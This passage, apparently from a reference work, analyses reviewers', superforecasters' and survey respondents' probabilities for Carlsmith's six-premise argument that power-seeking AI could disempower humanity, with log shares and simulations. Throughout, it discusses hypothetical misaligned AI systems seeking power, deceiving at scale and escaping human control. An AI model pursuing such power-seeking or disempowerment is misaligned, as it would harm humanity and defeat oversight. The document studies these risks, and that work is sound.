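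Part of the gap may come from different definitions. Soares wrote that he had replaced Carlsmith's definition with his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about, and that this might have shifted some of the disagreement from one premise to another. The systems he had in mind can carry out long chains of reasoning and invent dangerous technology, which makes them more threatening than the weakest APS systems. He also told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if general AI arrived after 2070, so changing his answer on timelines could change his later answers too.

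Lifland's worry about the number of developers fits this outlook, as do Kokotajlo's reasons. Kokotajlo expected APS systems around 2030 and thought much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, which could fail to happen in many ways.

### Why the optimists' numbers are low

Aschenbrenner differs from Carlsmith on three premises. He gave 25% for timelines because he thought advanced, long-range planning would be much harder to achieve than abilities such as human-level language. He gave 20% for disempowerment because he expected other powerful actors to keep any rogue system in check. As a comparison, he described China as a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and argued that competition still restrains it. He added that people fighting a rogue system would have narrow AI tools for cyber defence, and could bomb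 its data centres or send the navy to stop shipments of chips. He thought modern societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology. In 2020, for example, no country had deliberately infected volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines, although doing so might have saved months.

Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems doesn't help people unless people remain competitive. Humans check one another's power all the time, but chimpanzees are still at our mercy. He also didn't accept that many systems would have to conspire, because if nobody knows how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one builds a misaligned one. His reply seems strong against the claim that rivalry alone would protect people. It has less force against Aschenbrenner's more specific claim that people could use narrower AI tools to fight back, though Carlsmith regarded such tools as a temporary fix at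 best.

Aschenbrenner's most unusual answer is his 50% for catastrophe. He argued that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, so an AI that did take over would most likely have goals that were only slightly wrong. It might, for instance, maximise real economic output and neglect opera. He also thought that an AI might have better values than humans, since even a process as crude as evolution produced human morality. Carlsmith disagreed with both arguments. He thought that in most worlds where the first five premises hold, people would have wanted to stop the takeover but been unable to.

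Aschenbrenner's 0.5% may be low partly because he counted the same doubt in both of the last two premises. At premise 5, he wrote that he was mostly counting disempowerment that would be catastrophic. If he had counted only that kind, premise 6 would follow almost automatically, and his 50% there would apply the same doubt again. Replacing it with 100% doubles his product to 1%. He and Carlsmith also disagreed about alignment difficulty, although both put it at 40%. Aschenbrenner said that the vast majority of his 40% was for subtle misalignment, which Carlsmith didn't regard as a main type of problem.

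Aschenbrenner named two possibilities that could change his mind substantially: "foom", a very rapid jump in a single system's capability, and long-running deception by many systems at once. Neither is one of the six premises, though both are relevant to disempowerment.

Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. He thought it plausible that developers would find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, and he gave the alignment difficulty premise a probability of 15%. He also found it hard to assign a probability to the permanent disempowerment of humanity because he couldn't picture which outcomes would count. For example, he could see arguments both for and against counting a world run by software copies of human minds, as the economist Robin Hanson imagined in *The Age of Em*. Carlsmith replied that the answer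 might depend on whether the copies are human and on how far people had intended the change, and he agreed that some versions would be edge cases.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith also found that they meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel was thinking of AlphaGo, which can improve a move by searching longer, and he doubted that its network would still be planning without the search. Carlsmith used the word more loosely, for any system that chooses its output by something like running a simulation. Garfinkel suspected that people underrated this difference as a source of disagreement about AI risk.

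Thorstad also wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, but he gave alignment difficulty 0.1%, a 150th of Garfinkel's figure. In 2023 he argued that although nearly any agent, including a toddler or a toad, would be better placed to achieve its goals if it had more power, it doesn't follow that the agent is disposed to try to disempower humanity. This is a good reason to want a better argument, but the lack of one isn't strong evidence that the claim is false, and 0.1% leaves almost no room for the possibility that power-seeking is hard to train out for reasons nobody has stated well. He and Garfinkel may therefore differ on this premise largely because they gave similar doubts different weight. Thorstad was also sceptical that any disempowerment would be permanent, which fits his 0.5% for premise 5.

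Anonymous 2 thought that the report neglected links between AI accidents and human misuse of AI, and that misuse might itself provide the warning shots. They put the last premise far below 0.1%, which taken literally means that it would almost certainly not be a catastrophe if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly everyone. They more likely gave the probability of the whole sequence of events. If we replace that answer with Carlsmith's 95% and treat the missing answer for alignment difficulty as 100%, the product of their probabilities could be anywhere up to about 0.5%. If they did misread the question, that could have lowered their product by a factor of about a thousand.

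### Two routes to 2%

Wallace and Anonymous 1 both stated a total probability of 2%. Wallace gave 10% for timelines and 95% for high-impact failures, while Anonymous 1 gave 90% for timelines and 10% for high-impact failures. Wallace suspected that people won't know how to make an APS system until they understand a good deal about AI goals and motivations, so such systems would arrive late and be easier to align. Anonymous 1 expected the systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but trusted warning shots and ordinary feedback to prevent large-scale failures.

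Wallace and Anonymous 1 start with almost the same total. If both learned that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, Wallace's total would rise to 17%, nearly seven times Anonymous 1's, which would barely move, to 2.5%. If they then learned that the next three premises had also come true, so that AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, their totals would be close again, at 75% for Wallace and 63% for Anonymous 1.

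We can therefore infer little from their shared 2% about what either would want done. Research into whether planning agents are feasible could change Wallace's estimate a lot but Anonymous 1's hardly at all. Anonymous 1 has more reason to care whether companies and governments learn from small failures.

### Dividing the spread across the panel

Log shares divide the gap between two people. For a whole panel, the equivalent calculation uses the covariance between the logarithm of each premise and the logarithm of the product:

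share of a premise = covariance of ln(answer) with ln(product) ÷ variance of ln(product)

A premise's share is large when answers to it vary a lot and the reviewers who score it low also have low products. The share can be negative if those reviewers tend to have high products. The shares again add up to 100%, and with only two people they equal the log shares.

Eight reviewers other than Thorstad and Soares answered all six questions on Carlsmith's terms. The first column below covers those eight, and the other columns show the results with a different group or a single answer changed. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

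| Premise | Eight reviewers | Without Garfinkel | With Thorstad | With Thorstad at 1% on alignment difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 20% | 18% | under 1% | 2% |
| 2. Incentives | 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 25% | 12% | 48% | 37% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 17% | 25% | 6% | 8% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 25% | 26% | 36% | 43% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 11% | 15% | under 1% | under 1% |

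No premise stands out as the main source of disagreement among the eight reviewers. Disempowerment and alignment difficulty each account for a quarter of the spread, and timelines and high-impact failures each account for a little less. Adding Soares's quick answers changes no share by more than three percentage points.

Adding Thorstad changes nearly all of these results. The highest product among the other eight reviewers is about 108 times the lowest, and Thorstad's is about 18,000 times lower than that lowest one. Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so his chain supplies 77% of the total for the nine reviewers, and the shares mostly reflect his answers. He gave very low probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, so those premises have the largest shares. He had by far the lowest total but gave timelines 75%, which was higher than most, and this nearly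 cancels the tendency among the other eight for low totals to go with long timelines.

If he had given 1% for alignment difficulty instead of 0.1%, disempowerment would have the largest share, and few people can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

A reader of the published reviews suggested that people should be more hesitant to give very low probabilities in a chain than very high ones. An answer of 100% has the same effect as leaving the premise out, which nobody would find alarming, while an answer near zero brings the final probability close to zero whatever the other answers are. A single answer near zero therefore needs more support than one near 100%, though Thorstad could still be right, because one false premise is enough to defeat the argument. Another reader defended extreme probabilities in general, arguing that a person who considers millions of distinct possibilities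 must think most of them very unlikely.

Measured in percentage points, Thorstad's estimate hardly affects the spread. His total is only 0.4 points below Garfinkel's, and most of the spread comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The difference between a sceptic's estimate of 0.4% and one of 0.00002% may not matter to someone deciding whether AI risk deserves serious money, but it should matter to someone trying to understand why the sceptics reject the argument.

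The figures for the eight aren't very stable either. Without Garfinkel, the share for alignment difficulty falls from 25% to 12%, and without Aschenbrenner, the share for disempowerment falls from 25% to 18%. The group is small, and Open Philanthropy invited some of its members because it expected them to disagree, so these percentages describe only this group. The share for incentives stays low through all of these changes among the eight, which at least suggests that few of them would change their totals much if they settled that premise.

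### What the reviewers thought later

Carlsmith's collection contains only one set of answers from each reviewer, the latest from 2023, so it can't show whether the AI incidents of 2026 changed anyone's probabilities. Some reviewers have since said more about individual premises. By September 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2029, close to the 2030 in his review, and he still expected a terrible outcome by default. In 2026, Thorstad still argued that the case for instrumental convergence is too weak.

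Aschenbrenner's views on timelines seem to have changed more. In 2024, after working at OpenAI, he published an essay arguing that artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2027. If his answer on timelines rose from 25% to 100% and his other five answers stayed the same, the product of all six would rise only from 0.5% to 2%.

Timelines accounted for the largest share of Aschenbrenner's original disagreement with Carlsmith, at 42%, but they weren't the crux. If both put timelines at 100%, Carlsmith's product would be 7.9% and Aschenbrenner's 2.1%, so Carlsmith's would still be nearly four times as high, and the gap in percentage points would be larger than before. Setting timelines to 100% for all eight reviewers reduces the ratio of the highest product to the lowest from 108 to 42.

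The calculation may overstate the change in Aschenbrenner's timelines. In his review, he gave APS systems a substantially lower probability than human-level AI in general, so someone who expects general AI by 2027 needn't put premise 1 at 100%. But the calculation probably understates how much his total would rise if he did come to expect APS systems sooner. He had written that his longer timelines for them were an important part of his optimism about alignment, because people would have more experience and better tools by the time dangerous systems arrived. If the systems come early, that reason is weaker, and his probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment should rise too. Doubling his 20% for disempowerment, for example, would take the total from 2% to 4%.

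## The superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises

Open Philanthropy gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, to have them review Carlsmith's report and estimate probabilities for his premises. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023.

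In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters each read the report alone and completed nearly the same survey as the twelve reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts for each question.

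The table compares Carlsmith's 2021 answers with the medians from both rounds. The products and log shares are this reference's own calculations.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Forecasters alone, September 2022 | Forecasters, May 2023 | Log share of the gap, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | −6% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | −4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | −12% |
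| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 65% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 27% |
| Product of the answers | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

The forecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, although their final total was lower, at 1% compared with his 5%. Their medians for those premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they thought it more likely that people will have both the means and the motive to build APS systems and will find the safe ones much harder to build. This is why these premises have negative log shares. If the forecasters had accepted Carlsmith's figures for the first three premises and kept their own for the rest, the product of all their probabilities would have been 49 times smaller than his instead of 25 times.

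The two chains are also close after the fourth premise. The forecasters' medians imply a 10% chance that power-seeking AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's answers imply 14%. But given that much damage, Carlsmith's last two answers imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, while the forecasters' imply 2%. If such a disaster happened, their estimates of existential catastrophe would therefore differ 19-fold, unless it changed their minds about how such disasters end.

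Other evidence suggests that sceptics' doubts often concern these later steps. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study of sceptics and worried participants, reports which questions each group would learn most from. For the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, these tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while for the worried group they tended to be about alignment and research on it. Progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, didn't seem to be a strong crux for either group.

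### Why the medians don't multiply to the median total

The log shares in the table divide a 25-fold gap, between 5.1% and 0.2%. But the forecasters' median stated total was 1%, which puts the gap between their stated total and Carlsmith's at only about fivefold.

Multiplying the median answers to each premise doesn't necessarily give the median overall probability, because the median answers to different premises usually come from different people. Suppose three people each estimate two premises. Ann gives 20% and 90%, and Ben gives 90% and 20%, so each has an overall probability of 18%. If Carla gives 20% to both, the median for each premise is 20%, and the medians multiply to 4%. If she gives 90% to both, the medians multiply to 81%. The median overall probability is 18% in either case, so the product of the medians can be far too low or far too high even when everyone multiplies correctly.

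The median answers of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers multiply to about 9%, which is too high, since their median stated total is a little under 3%. (Of Soares's answers, the 9% counts only the one on timelines, because he gave his considered answers to a shorter version of the argument. Including his quick answers to the other five premises raises the product to nearly 14%.) The reviewers who thought the risk was low doubted different premises, as Wallace and Anonymous 1 did. Each premise therefore got fairly high answers from most of the panel, which kept the medians up, but many reviewers gave one or two low answers that brought down their own totals.

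The forecasters followed the same pattern when they worked alone. Twelve of the twenty-one gave at least one premise a probability of 5% or less, although no premise had a median below 13.5%. The premise medians multiply to 0.9%, about three times the median of the overall probabilities they stated, which was 0.3%.

By May 2023 the error had reversed, and the product of the medians was about a fifth of the stated total. Between the two rounds, the risk implied by the premise medians fell by about three quarters, while the median stated total roughly tripled. The public spreadsheet lists individual answers only for the first round, so it doesn't show why the two figures moved in opposite directions. The new forecasters may have had different views, or people may have revised their totals without going back to the premises. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the rounds, which may have helped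 raise the median for timelines.

This makes the log shares for the final round less certain than they look. The forecasters' product has to rise by a factor of 4.8 to reach a total of 1%, and the medians don't show which premises should rise. If the whole correction goes to disempowerment, that premise rises from 5% to 24%. Its share of the remaining gap with Carlsmith is then 31%, well behind high-impact failures (58%) and catastrophe (53%). If each of the last three premises rises by the same factor instead, disempowerment's share is 95%. The forecasters' doubts clearly fall in the second half of the chain, but the medians don't establish that disempowerment is the crux.

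### Multiplying and estimating directly

Good Judgment's survey included a question that the twelve reviewers weren't asked. It described the multiple-stage objection, including the worry that people avoid extreme probabilities even when they're warranted. It then asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

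The published spreadsheet has no column for the replies, but comparing each forecaster's stated total with the product of their answers gives some of the same information. Seventeen forecasters gave a number for every premise and for the total, using a single definition of the terms. For thirteen of them, the total matches the product or nearly does. Three stated a higher total, and one stated a lower total (12%, against a product of 16%). This is only weak evidence that the chain pushed anyone's number down, because a forecaster who multiplied their answers and wrote down the result would match perfectly, even if they would have guessed something quite different beforehand, as Garfinkel said he would have.

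Two of the mismatches are very large. One AI expert gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and stated a total of 5%, although their six answers multiply to about 0.007%. Another gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the same premises and stated a total of 15%, although their six answers multiply to 0.4%. That total is impossible if it and the 10% mean what the survey asked for, because the probability that all six premises hold can't be higher than the 10% given to the last one.

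The most likely explanation is that these two forecasters didn't treat the later premises as conditional on the earlier ones. If the first forecaster meant that the chances were about 7% for the trillion-dollar damage ever happening, 5% for disempowerment and 6% for catastrophe, the stated total of 5% is fairly consistent with those figures. Multiplying the answers would then count the same doubts several times. It would also make both forecasters look like extreme sceptics because of their low probabilities for the last three premises, even though their stated totals were at least as high as Carlsmith's.

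Other forecasters had trouble with the wording. One AI expert gave two sets of answers, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them because the two sets were distorting the medians. A non-expert stated a total of "20% or around 0%". That person's answers multiply to about 0.0002%, so "around 0%" may have been the product and 20% a direct estimate, although 20% was also their answer for the last premise.

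The forecasters also disagreed with one another more than the medians show. In the first round, their stated totals ranged from effectively zero to 15%, and three forecasters gave totals clearly above Carlsmith's 5%. Expertise in AI made little difference to the overall level of concern. The median total was about 0.15% for the AI experts and 0.35% for the non-experts who gave a number. Despite their similar totals, the two groups differed somewhat on individual premises. The AI experts gave higher probabilities for alignment difficulty (a median of 65% against 40%) and lower ones for high-impact failures (13.5% against 40%).

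### General intelligence and a later deadline

The contract also covered four forecasts outside the chain. The final median probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The forecasters put the chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 at 80%, twice their figure for AGI by that year.

These answers are consistent, because the APS definition is less demanding than general intelligence and Carlsmith's premise is only that people could build such a system, not that one will exist. He still wondered whether the differences in definition justified so large a gap. If the forecasters had fairly limited systems in mind when they gave 80% for timelines, that would also help explain their later answers, because limited systems are less likely to disempower everyone. Some of the disagreement over premises 4 and 5, and some of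 the forecasters' greater worry about timelines, would then come from their imagining more limited systems than Carlsmith did.

For the fourth forecast, the superforecasters estimated the chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Their median was 6%. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4% for the whole sequence, more than ten times the 0.2% implied by the six premise medians and a little over twice the stated total. The 2.4% is also a product of medians, so it may be off in the same way, but it's another reason to doubt that 0.2% represents what the forecasters believed.

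The later deadline could explain the rest of the difference. Carlsmith's chain stops in 2070, and a forecaster who expects AI to gain power slowly would put much of the danger after that. The study of sceptics and worried participants found substantial evidence that the two groups disagreed less over longer horizons. Forecasters who give disempowerment a low probability may therefore sometimes mean "not by 2070" rather than "never", and the wording of the premise doesn't distinguish between the two.

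### Whether the last premise is a forecast

Carlsmith gave the last premise 95% and the forecasters gave it 40%, but he regarded it as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. His definition of existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. To apply it, a forecaster has to decide what would make the future valuable and whether a world run by machines could have that value. A good record at predicting elections or oil prices doesn't show that someone can judge these questions well.

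A commenter on Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) had reached a similar conclusion. The commenter combined the last three premises into one, gave it about 95%, and mostly ignored the question of catastrophe because it involved ethics, decision theory and even physics. Their total was about 50%.

The first-round answers look more like two opposed positions than varying degrees of confidence in one. Of the twenty forecasters who gave a usable number for this premise, seven gave 20% or less and nine gave 95% or more. Nobody gave a figure between 20% and 50%, the range that contains the final median. When answers cluster at both ends, a few people changing sides or joining can move the median a long way, so its fall from 76.5% to 40% doesn't necessarily mean that most forecasters changed their minds.

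The split follows AI expertise quite closely, with a median of 20% among the experts and above 95% among the non-experts. It isn't obvious why knowing about AI would make someone so much less worried about human disempowerment. Some experts may have expected AI systems to treat people well, or to create something valuable of their own. But at least two of the low answers came from the forecasters who seem to have read the later premises as unconditional, and with so few people, such misreadings could explain much of the difference.

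The premise is partly ethical, but it also depends on what the systems would want and how they would treat the remaining humans. Without it, we can compare the two chains on premises that are mostly factual. The first five premises multiply to 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the forecasters, a tenfold gap, and the disempowerment premise accounts for 89% of it. So the disagreement about ethics, if that is what it is, explains some of the difference between the full products, but not most of it.

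### How far to defer

Carlsmith moved his estimates only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. The written arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust numbers without persuasive arguments behind them, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already considered that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. By then his own total was above 10%, at least ten times the superforecasters'.

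He accepted that he should become a little less worried, since higher numbers from the forecasters would have made him more worried. How far he should move depended on how surprising the result was, and he thought he would have predicted lower numbers if asked beforehand. He treated the exercise as one of several signs that outside observers disagreed with him. Markets and academic economists also seem to expect explosive growth from AI less than he does.

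He also conceded that much of the skill in forecasting may lie in deciding how much weight each consideration deserves, which people find hard to put into words. If he is right, the forecasters could have good judgement and still write unpersuasive reviews. Their probabilities would then be some evidence even without persuasive arguments, particularly since Good Judgment chose them for their accuracy and most of them had no professional stake in whether AI is dangerous.

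The blogger Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above the figures from a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), his essay about it, he said that exercises combining experts and superforecasters seemed trustworthy, but he found it strange that the two groups differed so much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about 2%, while the domain experts' was 12%.

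The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. That counts against deferring to superforecasters simply because they are superforecasters, but it doesn't favor the more worried experts either. Accuracy on questions that resolve within three years is also little evidence of anyone's ability to judge whether a trillion-dollar AI disaster would end in permanent disempowerment.

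One participant complained that there was hardly any debate in their part of the tournament. Good Judgment's forecasters had to review a long report premise by premise, so they probably thought more about this argument before giving their probabilities.

A person who wants to defer to the superforecasters still has to choose which of their estimates to adopt. If Carlsmith had replaced his 2021 answers with theirs on only the first three premises, his total would have doubled to 10%. This would be reasonable for someone who trusts forecasters on technology and economics but not on the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. Adopting their answer on high-impact failures as well would have lowered his total to 4%, and adding disempowerment would have lowered it to 0.5%, even if he had kept his own 95% for catastrophe. Adopting their stated total instead would have given him 1%.

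## Surveys and simulations built on the six premises

The reviewers and the superforecasters read Carlsmith's report before they answered. In 2022 a health economist who writes online as Froolow surveyed a less formal group about a version of the same chain. The group consisted of 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, where many people worry about AI. Froolow entered the essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, in an FTX Future Fund contest for arguments that would change the fund's estimates. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AGI.

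Froolow adapted the chain to the contest by dropping the timelines premise, because respondents assumed that AGI had arrived, and by removing the 2070 deadline. Froolow also added a premise that excluded disasters people cause on purpose by giving an AI a destructive task. The log shares in the table are this reference's own calculation.

| Premise, given AGI and the earlier premises | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts | Log share of the gap |
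|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | −5% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% | 8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 23% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 2% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 62% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 10% |
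| Product of the averages | 18.7% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Average stated total | 23.2% | 39.1% | |

The experts differed from the other respondents mainly on whether people could stop a misbehaving AI. They put the chance of failure at about three in four, while Froolow describes the non-experts as giving roughly even odds. (The column for all respondents includes the experts. Without them, the figure for the other 28 is about 46%, if everyone answered the question.) This premise passes the test for a crux, because using either group's figure for it in both columns would shrink the gap between their products from 11 percentage points to 5 or less.

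The survey's wording probably made the fifth premise more important than it is in Carlsmith's version. His fourth premise requires AI systems to do a trillion dollars of damage, so some of the doubt about human defences belongs there. Froolow's fourth premise requires only that the AI have the power to do damage, which leaves nearly all of that doubt for the fifth. The experts were also self-identified, some only marginally, and Froolow suspected that people who already found AI alarming were more likely to become experts.

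### Whether the totals matched the products

Froolow thought the answers were consistent because the stated totals were close to the products. For the whole group, the stated total was 23.2% and the product was 18.7%. But 18.7% is a product of averages, which, like a product of medians, can mislead because it may not resemble any respondent's own product.

In a later reply to a reader, Froolow multiplied each respondent's answers together and averaged the products using the geometric mean of odds, the same method that gave the average stated total of 23.2%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.) The result was about 2.3%, a tenth of the average stated total. The ordinary average of the products was 17.3%, so the 2.3% reflects a number of respondents whose products were close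 to zero.

Part of this tenfold gap may come from how Froolow prepared the data. Froolow changed every answer of 0% to 1%, which raised stated totals of zero to 1%, while the product of several small answers could still be far below 1%. Missing survey data may also have had some effect. Even so, the two averages are too far apart to match, and some respondents must have stated totals well above the products of their own answers. The survey therefore doesn't show that people who multiply their answers get roughly the number they would have given directly.

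### How the simulation reached 1.6%

Froolow borrowed the simulation from a 2018 paper on alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. It pools everyone's answers to each premise. A spreadsheet then draws one answer at random from each of the six pools and multiplies them together. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times and treated each product as the level of risk in one possible world.

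About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%, which Froolow called the best estimate. The ordinary average was 9.65%.

Many of the products are low because one low answer sharply reduces the product and high answers can't offset it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Froolow argued that people overlook this when they reason about a chain because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

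The spreadsheet draws each of the six answers separately from a pool of 42 people, so practically every simulated world combines the opinions of several people. The chance that all six answers in a draw come from the same person is about one in 130 million.

Suppose one person gives 0.9 to each of three premises and another gives 0.1 to each. Their own totals are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. Drawing each answer from either person at random gives eight equally likely combinations:

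| Answers drawn | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 0.9 | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two of 0.9 and one of 0.1 | 3 | 8.1% |
| One of 0.9 and two of 0.1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| Three of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1% |

The eight products average 12.5%, about a third of 36.5%. Six of the eight combinations match neither person's opinions, since neither person is confident about one premise and doubtful about another. The geometric mean is 2.7% for both the two real totals and all eight combinations. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, as in Froolow's method, gives 4.9% for the real totals and 3.2% for the combinations. The same two sets of opinions can therefore yield a "best estimate" of 36.5% or 2.7%, depending on what one averages and how.

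The difference between the two ordinary averages comes from the way the answers go together. For two premises with answers x and y,

average of (x × y) = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive when people who give high answers to one premise also give high answers to the other. Drawing answers at random makes the covariance zero, which lowers the average if people are consistently optimistic or pessimistic across premises.

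Recombining reviewers' answers can also create disagreement about the final probability. Wallace and Anonymous 1, two of Carlsmith's reviewers, both arrived at about 2%, but for opposite reasons. If we pick one of their two answers at random for each premise and multiply the picks together, the results range from 0.08% to 49% and average 6.6%, although neither reviewer would accept a figure near 49%.

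### The objections and Froolow's replies

Readers of the essay soon raised correlation as a problem. One thought that researchers who are optimistic about one stage tend to be optimistic about the others, because their estimates come from different models of the world. Random drawing would hide this. The essay itself calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and Froolow agreed that if the essay had a critical flaw, it was probably here. Froolow replied with a table of correlations between the answers. The correlations were stronger than chance but mostly involved alignment difficulty. A shorter chain that merged some closely related premises had also given similar results. The reader found the correlations smaller than expected and somewhat reassuring.

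Froolow also compared the simulation with the products of each respondent's own answers, and estimated that ignoring correlation had lowered the result by perhaps half. Froolow thought this was tolerable given how uncertain everything else was. Comparing 1.6% with 2.3% is a weak test of this effect, though, because shuffling answers doesn't change a geometric mean of probabilities and only slightly changes a geometric mean of odds when the probabilities are low. The arithmetic means, which are a better test, were 17.3% for real respondents and 9.65% for the recombined answers, so the respondents' answers were correlated enough to matter.

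The choice of average drew even more criticism. An employee of the FTX Foundation, commenting in a personal capacity, described a bet that pays only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second is biased, and is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. At that probability, a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so someone using it would wrongly turn the bet down.

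Another reader found the same problem in the simulation, where 7.6% of worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, already more than 1.6%.

Froolow replied that forecasters have good reasons to pool opinions using the geometric mean of odds, but held this view only weakly and cared more about the distribution. To explain why, Froolow gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If a builder says the risk is 50% when a particular electrician did the wiring and 1% when anyone else did, the owner should find out who did it. This is a good reason to look for evidence that separates dangerous worlds from safe ones, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability to act on before anyone has that evidence.

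The result also depended heavily on extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow called this an important limitation. After trimming, only the answers on containment (whether people could stop the AI) still varied by as much as a factor of ten.

Other readers objected that all of this relied on a single chain in which catastrophe needs every step to happen. Uncertainty would push the result the other way in a survival chain, where humanity needs several things to go right. Froolow answered that Carlsmith's was the only published model with probabilities, that critics who favored a different structure should publish their own models, and that structure needed its own essay. Froolow also narrowed some of the essay's claims to the kind of catastrophe in the contest question.

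The survey identified where respondents disagree, while the simulation mostly carried uncertainty about the premises through to the total risk. Froolow did use the simulation to test which premise best distinguishes simulated worlds with a risk below 3% from those above 35%. He concluded that research on containment would be the most informative, although the summary of the contest entry names alignment difficulty instead. Because the simulation draws answers at random, a premise ranks high in this test mainly when the answers to it vary a lot. The test doesn't show whether the people who doubted containment also had low total risk estimates.

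### Adding a race against time

Froolow's second essay, written for a later Open Philanthropy contest, changed the structure of the model. Carlsmith's chain covers the steps that lead to catastrophe, but not the possibility that something else happens first. Froolow compared the chain to a hurdler running alone and added two rivals. One is an unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. The other is a solution to the alignment problem so complete that it ends the danger from uncontrolled AI.

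The model reused the 2022 survey. It fixed the premise probabilities at their averages, drew the dates of the main events at random from the respondents' answers, and counted which event came first in thousands of simulations. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, accounting for the order of events lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of this drop came from simulations in which another disaster happened first, so it doesn't measure how much safer humanity would be overall.

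Using the whole range of dates mattered because the median dates were close together. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so a model using only the medians would have alignment solved a few years too late. About a fifth of respondents, however, expected alignment to be solved first. In the simulation, moving the arrival of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had more time to find a solution.

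The fall to 6.7% may be partly double counting. A respondent who expected researchers to solve alignment in time might already have given lower answers to the later premises, and the race then reduces the risk again for the same reason. Froolow admitted limited expertise in alignment and thought treating it as one discovery was probably unrealistic. Froolow also warned that the model could be "simple, compelling and wrong" because it makes specific predictions about dates, even though nobody knows whether governments will speed up or slow down funding for alignment research.

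The six premises don't mention whether alignment comes before catastrophe, which is a plausible crux. The essay doesn't show whether it is a crux, because the model averages the premise answers and draws the dates separately. The fifth of respondents who expected alignment first might have had much lower totals than the rest, or about the same.

### An interactive version of the chain

Members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in 2023, using the modelling software Analytica. A user sets a probability for each of the six premises with a slider, and the model shows the running product after each one, ending with the probability of existential catastrophe. The user can also load the reviewers' estimates, weight some reviewers more than others, and add uncertainty around each estimate.

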